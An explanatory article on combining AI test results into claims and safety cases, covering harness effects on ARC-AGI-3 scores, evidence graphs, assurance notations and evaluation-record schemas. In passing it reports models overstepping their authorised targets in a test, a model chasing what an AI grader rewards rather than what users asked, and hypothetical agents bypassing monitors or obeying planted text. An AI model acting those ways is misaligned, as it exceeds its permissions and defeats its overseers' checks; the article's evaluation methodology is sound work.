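# Combining different kinds of AI test results into one argument

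## Why results from different tests do not simply add up

Combining AI test results means using several evaluations of an AI system to support one claim about it, such as that it can do a certain kind of work or that a company can safely release it to the public. Most serious claims need several results because no single test covers everything the claim is about. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate the same systems, but each uses its own tasks, software, scoring rules and assumptions about who might misuse the system. Comparing or averaging their results is therefore often a mistake, even when the results are all percentages and the comparison looks simple.

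### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. It puts an AI model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ARC Prize counts the actions the model needs on each level and compares the count with that of people who were new to the game. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

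In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on an ARC Prize test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports results on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models like for like. On that setup, Astra scored 70.3%, about 11 points behind the 81.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would make Astra appear to lead by almost 19 points, because the two scores come from different setups.

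The two setups differ in their harness, the software that runs a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains the difference. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

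OpenAI has a fair objection to treating the Standard score as simply the true one. It argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard software threw away its models' reasoning and cut off their history, whereas OpenAI trains its models to keep both and deploys them that way in its own products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score with separate labels, because the two are useful for different questions. That seems right, since someone who will run Astra through OpenAI's own interface should look at the adapter score, while someone who wants to know how models perform under one minimal interface should look at the Standard one.

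| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |

Fable's 97.7% is probably its adapter score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it in a single ARC-AGI-3 column for all models without naming a harness, but the figures in that column for Argon and both versions of Astra match their adapter scores. If Fable's does too, Astra leads by about two points when each model runs on its own company's adapter, and Fable leads by 11 points when both run on the same harness.

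The gap between adapter and Standard scores varies between models, as the last column of the table shows, and also within a model, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for the adapter. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the adapter scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, while the Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The Standard score was higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort.

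The same column on the results page can also mislead anyone tracking progress. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. But the July score comes from the Standard harness and the September score from the adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the gain was 55 points. OpenAI had led with the 99.9% when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model had produced both September scores, one with the adapter and one on the Standard harness.

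### The basic terms

Disputes like this one are hard to follow without a few terms, which testers do not always use consistently.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A procedure that puts a system through chosen tasks under chosen conditions and records what it does | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Metric | The rule that turns those records into a number | Actions used, relative to a human baseline |
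| Harness | The software that runs a test: it builds prompts, calls the model, supplies tools and scores outputs | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| Judge | The person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or a harm | A doctor who reads a chatbot's answers and marks the dangerous ones |
| Threat model | A statement of who might cause harm, with what goals, access and resources | A fraudster with an ordinary paid account and a week to spare |
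| Estimand | The exact quantity that a test result should estimate | The chance that one attempt at a task succeeds |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A developer's written argument for letting an AI agent work on its servers |

The estimand, the quantity a test estimates, is the least familiar of these and causes the most trouble. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8² = 36% in two attempts and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, in ten. A tester could honestly report any of the three figures as the model's "success rate". For example, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built reached 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by running one Claude model on every game, then a stronger one on any game that scored below 80, and keeping the higher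 of the two scores. That figure is a sound estimate of what the pair of models achieves with a second chance, but a poor estimate of what either model achieves in one attempt.

### Five kinds of difference

Test results can differ in metric, threat model, data distribution, environment and the version of the system tested. Each difference leads to a different kind of mistake when combining the results.

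Metrics can differ even when the behaviour is identical. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with the adapter, ARC Prize reports a score of 98.6%, fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures measure different quantities, so they do not conflict. Results are harder to compare when different metrics share a name. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an "alignment" measure on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and the previous best, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and kept personal data private. Mowshowitz finds the same model "pretty misaligned", because it pursues what an AI grader will reward and drifts from what the user asked for. Both observations can be true, because they concern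 different behaviours. Treating such results as measures of the same thing because they share a label can make them seem to contradict or confirm each other when they do neither.

The choice of judge can also change how models rank. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 in a few places, including two tests in which a judge grades a finished piece of work.

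A difference in threat model is easier to overlook because the score doesn't show it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test measures whether the model itself oversteps on a task given in good faith. The 0% has almost no bearing on whether the model would obey a criminal who orders it to attack a stranger's computers, so citing it as evidence of protection against that danger credits the system with an untested defence.

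A model's overall success rate depends on the mix of cases in a test, called the data distribution. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.78% on the semi-private set. Any overall success rate is a weighted average. If a share *w* of the tasks is easy and the rest are hard, the rate is *w* times the success rate on easy tasks plus (1 − *w*) times the rate on hard ones. A model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones will score 74% on a test with 80% easy tasks and 26% on a test with 20% easy tasks. A reader who ignores the mix will think the model got worse between the tests, or will expect it to score 74% in an office where most of the work is hard.

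A model's environment is everything around it while it runs, including the harness, its tools and its permissions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in an outside team's harness that let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it built a maze solver, a combat solver and a program to track patrols. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together, and points out that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It is a mistake to credit the model with what its environment contributes. In safety testing, the same mistake can make an agent seem safer than it is, because an agent that did no harm in a test without such tools may be able to do a great deal of harm once a company connects it to email and a payment system.

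Combining results from different versions of a system can produce claims about a system that nobody tested. "Astra", for example, is the name of two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62.7% and 70.3% on the same Standard harness. A version also includes more than the trained model, such as the reasoning effort, the standing instructions and any filters around the model. The 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol was measured with its production safeguards off. If GPT-6 Astra was tested with safeguards on, part of the drop to 0% would be due to them. The 0% also applies only to GPT-6 Astra, and is at most a reason for optimism about GPT-6.2 Astra until somebody repeats the test on that model.

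### Comparing, averaging and arguing

How much these differences matter depends on how the results are used. People use them in three ways, and often switch from one to another without noticing.

Comparing two results shows which system did better, or whether one system improved, only if everything except the thing being compared stays fixed. This is why it was so easy to compare the ARC-AGI-3 figures incorrectly.

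Averaging combines many results into one score. Testing firms do this to rank models, and the rankings are useful, but they depend on the choice of weights and settings. Mowshowitz reports that the index of one such firm, Artificial Analysis, ranks Fable 5.2 first at its maximum effort setting but level with its rivals at the next setting down. A more serious problem for safety claims is that a good result in one area makes up for a bad result in another, so a high score for politeness to customers would offset a low score for a tendency to delete their files.

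Using several results to support one claim is different from averaging them. Suppose a company wants to claim that its AI agent will not damage any computer outside its assigned job. In one test, the agent attempted to leave its target in 0% of trials. In another, a monitoring program caught 90% of the forbidden commands that engineers planted. An inspection also found no open network route out of the agent's sandbox, the closed area in which it runs. The average of 0% and 90% is 45%, but that figure doesn't measure anything. The results still support each other well, because the agent rarely tries to leave, the monitor stops most attempts, and the sandbox should contain the rest.

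The reasoning that joins these results depends on conditions of its own. The planted commands must resemble what the agent would really do, and the monitor and the sandbox must not share a weakness that would make both fail at once. These conditions are called side-claims, and if one is false, the argument can fail even though every test result is correct. The variety that spoils a comparison can strengthen an argument, because three measurements of the same thing would have given the company no information about its monitor or its sandbox. Decisions about whether to release a system mostly need this kind of argument, and building one is the hardest of the three jobs to do well.

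Four approaches to it are standard, and they are complementary:

- A common schema is an agreed list of fields for recording each result, so that a reader can see at once whether two results differ in harness, judge or version.
- An evidence graph links a claim to the results, assumptions and sources that support or undermine it.
- Statistical pooling merges several estimates of the same quantity into one more precise estimate.
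- Confidence calculation turns an assessor's trust in each part of an argument into a figure for the whole.

### Where safety cases come from

People were arguing explicitly from mixed evidence to claims about safety long before modern AI. The practice developed in industries where a single accident can kill hundreds of people and where nobody can establish safety by waiting to count the accidents. Britain began to license nuclear sites after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. The method spread to the North Sea after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that operators should have to show how they had identified and controlled their major hazards, and regulations in 1992 required a document showing this, called a safety case, for offshore installations.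 Defence, railways and aviation adopted similar practices.

A safety case can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that preparing the safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise, spoiled by a general assumption that an aircraft with so many years of service must be safe anyway. The people who compiled it had looked for support for a conclusion they already held.

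AI researchers and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) began using the method in earnest in 2024, and by 2026 it was part of both company policy and regulation. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for a safety case review before the public launch of a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic has published reports that combine several kinds of evidence into an argument about how likely its models are to sabotage human work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to send regulators a report on each of their most capable models justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable, though they need not call it a safety case. In each case the developer writes the argument about its own product, as the Nimrod's manufacturer did, so an outside reader needs to be able to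 trace every result back to the conditions under which it was obtained.

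## Stating the claim and linking evidence to it

No test can support or refute the claim "the model is safe". A test runs one version of a system on chosen tasks and counts certain outcomes, and this claim doesn't specify the version, the tasks or the outcomes. It also doesn't fit the usual definition of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats, because the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The first step is to write a specific claim, because its wording determines which results are relevant.

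### A claim that tests can bear on

The company from the earlier example wants to claim that its AI agent will not damage any computer outside its assigned job. This claim is better than "the model is safe" because it specifies a harm, but it does not state most of the conditions. The table adds them, using invented details.

| Part of the claim | Open question | Answer for the agent |
|---|---|---|
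| System version | Which model, instructions, tools and safeguards? | Release 4.1, with its current instructions, tools, monitor and sandbox |
| Harm | What must not happen? | The agent changes or deletes anything on a computer outside its job |
| Threshold | How often is too often? | One job in 10,000 |
| Users | Who gives it work? | The company's own engineers |
| Attackers | Who might interfere, and with what access? | An outsider who can plant text in files the agent reads, but has no engineer's password |
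| Environment | Where does it run? | The company's internal network |
| Period | For how long does the claim hold? | 90 days after release |

The threshold needs some thought because the claim can be true while the company suffers a loss it did not expect. If engineers give the agent 20,000 jobs in the 90 days, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 means about two damaged computers.

The overall rate also depends on how often outsiders attack. Suppose the agent never strays on ordinary jobs but strays on one in 100 of the jobs that an outsider has tampered with. The overall rate stays under 1 in 10,000 only while outsiders tamper with fewer than one job in 100, and the company doesn't control how often they try. It is safer to make separate claims for ordinary jobs and jobs under attack.

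Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe outright, or at least as safe as a comparator such as its previous version. A constrained claim, like the one about the agent, is that the system is safe within set limits. A capability-limited claim rests on something the system cannot do, such as connect to outside databases. Comparisons are tempting when nobody can define absolute safety, but they are worth little if nobody tested the comparator. Lee and colleagues found that authors frequently left out the threshold or didn't establish whether anyone had ever assured the comparator.

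### Breaking the claim down

One test rarely covers a whole claim, so the next step is to split the claim into sub-claims that individual results can support. Different ways of splitting are sound under different conditions, even though they look alike on a diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through the main kinds of split in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety and assurance cases.

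A split by hazard works only if the list of hazards is complete, including combinations. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument with two hazards needs at least three sub-claims: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. The company's agent might stray because it misunderstands a job or because it obeys text that an outsider planted. Testing those two problems separately would miss planted text that exploits a badly worded job. A split by operating condition has the same requirement, so a list with "heavy load" and "network failure" also needs "heavy load during a network failure".

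Splitting a claim by component, such as model, monitor and sandbox, can miss failures that occur between components. The monitor may catch forbidden commands reliably, and the agent may send nearly all its commands through the monitor, yet a background program that the agent starts could bypass it. In one example, Lee and colleagues conclude that a document evaluation system is safe because each of its four layers (policy, testing, controls and monitoring) meets its criteria and the interfaces between them have been verified. That conclusion also needs the premise that the four sets of criteria cover everything that could go wrong.

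Some claims break down into a sequence of steps. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examine an example from Barrett and colleagues, where the claim is that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within a week. Monitoring must detect any novel cyber attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five days of detection, and the system must go offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. These time limits add up to exactly seven days, which leaves no time for anything between the steps, such as a manager's approval of the updated case.

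The remaining option is to support the same point with independent lines of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby combine software testing with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Each removes some concerns that the other leaves, so the argument needs both to be sound and can't fall back on one if the other fails. The two must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists among its known weaknesses that two claims about what the model cannot do rest on the same proxy evaluation, which tests a stand-in for the capability of concern. A flaw in that method would undermine both claims.

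### What a test measured and what people take it to mean

Every sub-claim eventually has to rest on a test result, and it is easy to claim more than the test showed. Assurance 2.0 guards against this by treating evidence in two steps.

The standard example comes from conventional software. Engineers test a program against its requirements and record how much of the code the tests exercised. The measured claim is that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of how coverage relates to reachability, and a side-claim that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code rather than the source code it was compiled from. If they used the source code, the measured claim is still true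 but no longer supports the useful claim.

It also helps to separate what was measured from what is concluded when reporting AI test results. "Release 4.1 sent no command outside its target in 500 trials" is a measured claim that anyone with the logs can check. The company wants to conclude from it that the agent rarely tries to leave its target on real jobs. Doubts about whether the trials resembled real jobs affect only that conclusion, and people who dispute the result can save time by working out which of the two statements they disagree about.

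The measured claim also needs precise wording. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a reliability testing example in which an analyst first claims that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do that if failures along the way don't count. The analyst changes the claim to N successive failure-free demands and no other failures, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. "The model refused 1,000 harmful requests" has the same defect as the first claim, since it is also true of a model that complied with 5,000 others.

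### Building an evidence graph

An evidence graph puts all these pieces into one structure, usually a diagram of boxes and arrows. The company could build one for its agent as follows.

1. The full claim goes at the top, with sub-claims about the model, the monitor and the sandbox below it. A support link runs between each sub-claim and the claim above.
2. The reasoning that joins them gets its own box, so that a critic can challenge it separately. Side-claims attach here, for example that every command passes through the monitor.
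3. Evidence boxes go at the bottom. Each one points to an actual file, such as a test log, and gives its provenance: who produced it, when, with which harness and on which version of the agent.
4. Reviewers add defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, and connect them by attack links to whatever they challenge.
5. The company answers each defeater with a counter-argument or new evidence, changes the agent or the claim, or records the doubt as unresolved.

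*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) classifies defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater challenges a claim, as when an engineer saw the agent edit another team's server during a pilot. An undermining defeater challenges a piece of evidence, as when the test log comes from release 4.0. An undercutting defeater challenges the reasoning. For example, the monitor's 90% catch rate may not carry over to the agent's own commands, because the commands that engineers planted to test the monitor were cruder than anything the agent would write. Bloomfield and Rushby also use "undercutting" for cases where there is too little evidence.

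Diemert defines the graph as *G* = (*N*, *E*, τ<sub>N</sub>, τ<sub>E</sub>, *id*, *text*). *N* is the set of nodes and *E* ⊆ *N* × *N* is the set of links, each an ordered pair of nodes. The functions τ<sub>N</sub> and τ<sub>E</sub> give every node and link a type, such as "claim" or "supports", while *id* and *text* give each node a label and its wording. The graph must also be acyclic, which means that no path along the links leads from a node back to itself, so no claim can help to support itself. A program can check that condition and find claims with no evidence beneath them. When someone replaces a test log, it can also list every claim that depended on that log.

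### Three notations

Two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), date from the 1990s and are mainly ways of drawing an argument for people to read. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the software standards body Object Management Group, specifies how to store an argument so that software can process it.

| Notation | Building blocks | What it is good for | Main weakness |
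|---|---|---|---|
| GSN | Goals (claims), strategies (reasoning), solutions (references to evidence), context, assumptions, justifications | Showing a reader the argument and its context; it also has symbols for counter-arguments | No built-in tracing to the underlying files |
| CAE | Claims, arguments, evidence | A short list of standard steps, each with conditions to check | No built-in tracing to the underlying files |
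| SACM | Packages for arguments, for artefacts such as test logs, and for terms | Tracing a claim to its files, and keeping vocabulary consistent | Needs software support |

GSN was slow to accommodate objections. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "dialectic", meaning challenge and reply, among the changes. Readers of a GSN diagram should also examine its assumptions closely, because Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a drawing tool, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

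The case for SACM comes largely from people who helped to create it. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), by its principal contributors, describes its advantages and maps both GSN and CAE to it, so a team can draw an argument in GSN and store it in SACM. *ACCESS* (2024) makes the same complaint about tracing in GSN and CAE, but acknowledges that no approach or tool yet produced the complete machine-readable cases that SACM makes possible. For a small argument that people will mostly read, GSN or CAE with careful file references is probably enough. SACM is worth the extra work when results change often and someone needs to find out quickly which claims they affect.

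### Letting software assemble the evidence

AI systems change often, and *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes building the graph automatically as developers build the system. Each test result becomes a machine-readable assertion with six parts: an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, evidence and context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model or dataset that changes if anyone alters it. Three kinds of rule then connect the assertions.

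Propagation rules update an assertion when developers transform the thing it describes. Sometimes the kind of assertion must change too. For example, the assertion that a dataset contains no personal information is either true or false, but after a model is trained on that dataset, Zhao wants a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to discover what was in its training data.

Aggregation rules combine the scores of parallel parts. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the lower score as a conservative value, but the pair can score lower than that. The two models might both be right on as few as 40% of inputs, and if the wrong answer wins whenever they disagree, the pair scores 0.4.

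Dependency rules make one property conditional on others. In Zhao's example, a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents is truthful only if its data passed certification and its search component finds the right documents often enough. Zhao writes these as necessary conditions, but the sample release check treats them as sufficient, even though a chatbot can retrieve an accurate document and still misreport it.

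Zhao tried the method on one illustrative case, a chatbot of this kind. Its collection starts with 8,000 documents at an accuracy of 0.95. Developers add 2,000 documents at 0.80, and the software calculates a new accuracy of (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92. After release, checks on a sample of 1,000 live queries show the rate of factual errors rising from 2% to 5%. Crossing the 3% limit alerts the engineers, and crossing the 4% limit restores the previous version.

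Zhao presents this as a proof of concept, and it shows that the bookkeeping can work, but not that the calculated values predict how a real system will behave. The example gives some reason for caution, because the chatbot starts with errors in 2% of its answers although its documents are only 92% accurate. Document accuracy and answer accuracy are different quantities, and a rule that substituted one for the other would produce a precise but wrong number. Zhao also accepts that the method works best with quantifiable and certain evidence, and proposes signed expert reviews for subjective matters such as whether a system's values are good.

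### Templates for recurring arguments

Lee and colleagues take on a different problem, which is that teams write each safety case from scratch and leave out important parts. Besides the three types of claim, they classify arguments and evidence:

- Arguments can show that layers of safeguards meet their criteria, that a system compares well with another, that its estimated risk is below a limit, that developers found and removed the cause of a failure, that the system lacks or cannot use a dangerous capability, or that it complies with a standard.
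- Evidence can come from tests and user studies, benchmarks, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records, or analysis of a model's internal workings.

The categories overlap on purpose and serve mainly as prompts. In a template, authors fill in the comparator or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence and the changes that would require a new assessment. The 112 studies suggest that authors need the prompting. Many used red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, without specifying whether the evidence was independent, recent or reproducible, and no more than about 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

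Lee and colleagues tried one template on a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. No correct scores existed, so they compared the consistency of human-AI pairs with that of human pairs. On 200 synthetic bids, reviews by two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and reviews by a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. They set a limit of 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

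That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. If each bid counts once, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid out of 200. Lee and colleagues also define the limit as a cap on the difference between the two processes (−0.2 points), but then compare it with the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. And they claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but the figures they report measure consistency. Consistency doesn't show fairness, because two reviewers who share a prejudice against small suppliers would also agree with each other.

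### What a finished graph can leave out

The bidding case has a claim, two arguments and evidence under both, so a program that checked for missing nodes would find nothing wrong. A support link records that somebody asserts a connection, and it looks the same whether the evidence is strong or nearly irrelevant. Some methods attach probabilities to the nodes, but these probabilities also come from people's judgement of each connection.

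A missing hazard is harder to notice than a weak link because nothing in the argument marks its absence. The usual defence is a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, which at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents a safety case with a side-claim that all residual risks have been identified. It also lists an open defeater to that side-claim, which is that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. It rates this defeater as high and adds that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. Leaving the doubt in the table is more useful to whoever must decide on release than marking the side-claim as satisfied.

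In a 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a more active search, in which a separate team builds a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. This team has no stake in the original list of hazards, and it needs only one strong defeater to succeed. It may waste effort on objections that have little to do with the original argument, but a countercase still seems worthwhile when the first team is arguing for the safety of its own product, as the people who compiled the Nimrod safety case were.

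## Recording results in a common format

The evidence boxes at the bottom of an evidence graph point to files that testers write in many different ways. A test log may contain every setting and every answer, while a table in a research paper may give only a percentage. A common schema puts both into one format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a schema and a public collection of results that uses it, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

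The paper describes version 0.2.2 of the schema. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind the project, was still reviewing that version in July 2026. Its *Review summary* lists 79 open comments and no resolved ones, so some fields will probably change.

### Five blocks of information

Each record describes one run of a test on one model. Its fields fall into five blocks, which help with different questions that arise when combining results.

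| Block | What it records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, whether they ran the test or copied the score, and how they are related to the model's developer | Are two results independent of each other? |
| Model and access | The model's identifier, and the online platform or local software that ran it | Do the results concern the same system? |
| Generation settings | Temperature (how random the outputs are), output limit, number of samples | Did the tests measure the same quantity? |
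| Metric meaning | Whether lower is better, the type and range of the score, its uncertainty | Can the scores go on one scale, or into one average? |
| Item-level data (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each item | How much does the result show, and which cases does it depend on? |

The metric block records whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The format includes access fields because the same model can give different outputs on different platforms. A separate field names the harness and its version.

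The company from the earlier example could record its test of release 4.1 as follows. The record is invented and shortened.

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "stay-on-target/example-co/agent-4.1/1790000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1790000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Co",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
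  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": { "id": "example-co/agent-4.1" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "stay-on-target",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "other" },
    "metric_config": { "lower_is_better": true },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.0, "uncertainty": { "num_samples": 500 } },
    "generation_config": { "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0 } }
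  }]
}
```

A reader can tell from this that the company tested its own product, that a low score is good, and that the 0 comes from 500 trials. Anyone repeating the test would still have to ask for the harness version and the output limit.

### What the collected records revealed

The results in the collection came in 31 formats, and most left out basic facts. The platform that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of all rows, but it appears in 27% of rows on average when each format is weighted equally. The figures differ so much because 71% of the rows come from a single source, the research-paper website alphaXiv.

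Missing details like these can hide large differences. LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, has two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 63.7 under HELM, a Stanford University harness, and 48.8 under another, lm-eval-harness. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon.

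Two numbers can also differ when the model's behaviour is the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The formula is *e*<sup>*L*/*N*</sup>, where *L* is the model's total prediction loss over the text and *N* is the text's length. For the model Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues report that the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 if *N* counts tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and 8.79 if *N* counts words. Someone who compared 5.47 for the original model with 8.79 for a compressed copy would mistake the change of unit for damage from compression.

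A formula connects the per-token and per-word figures, unlike the two LLaMA scores. The per-word figure is the per-token figure raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, so a reader could convert one into the other if the record included both the token and word counts.

Agent test results also vary with the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. The newer model therefore led by 36 points with Claude Code but trailed by 9 with CORE-Agent.

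Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores, item by item, with HELM's published ones. They could match the items in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The three failures all involved one benchmark, for which the two sets of results each had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers but no items in common. A data-processing library had changed the order of its rows between versions, so the same random seed picked different items. Matching by ID number would have paired answers to different questions without warning. The schema avoids this by identifying each item with a hash of its content.

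Some of the matched comparisons disagreed too. On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's published outputs for the model Pythia-6.9B were blank and scored zero because each had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. Some disagreement is expected there because the test samples answers at random. If a model gets an item right with probability *p* on each run, two independent runs agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is about 92% when *p* is 4%, but only 50% when *p* is 50%, even though both runs have the same expected overall score.

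### Measuring how much is missing

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and calculate four signals for readers:

- Reproducibility flags results whose records lack settings that someone would need to repeat the test.
- Reporting completeness is the share of a 28-field description that somebody has filled in for the benchmark.
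- Provenance shows who reported a score and whether anyone else has reported it.
- Comparability flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field. These fields are temperature and output limit, plus a few more for agents. On 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none. Only 1.8% of all pairs had reports from more than one party, so most scores can't be compared with a second report.

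The 5% threshold for comparability is crude, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores sampling error. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on two separate sets of 100 questions will differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. The flag is a reason to check the settings, but it doesn't show that they caused the difference.

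The definition of the reproducibility signal has since changed. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight setup items, including the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts. The coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results leave at least one applicable item undisclosed. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because both the definition and the collection are different. The new definition also has a loophole, because the check skips agent-only items when a record doesn't show whether the test involved an agent. A tester who mentions the scaffold must therefore disclose more to pass than one who doesn't.

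### The case for releasing every answer

Summary scores can hide problems that a fuller description of the test would not reveal. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish the test items, the model's responses and the score for each response. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The schema stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, because test harnesses often reword questions or add examples.

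One of its findings concerns a bAbI benchmark task meant to test simple deduction. The model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to work out what Emily fears. An analysis sorted 1,000 items into three groups based on which ones models tended to get right together. The groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly: "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The models' results therefore probably differ partly because the models tend to name different animals, whatever the premises. A safety case that cited the overall score as evidence of reasoning ability would be using the wrong measure.

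Item-level data can also expose faulty questions. The paper correlates models' scores on each item with their scores on the rest of the test. A correlation near or below zero suggests that the question may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Some items in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated poorly even though experts had reviewed them. Item-level data helps someone building a combined argument more directly, because they can use the individual scores to recalculate a success rate for their own mix of easy and hard cases.

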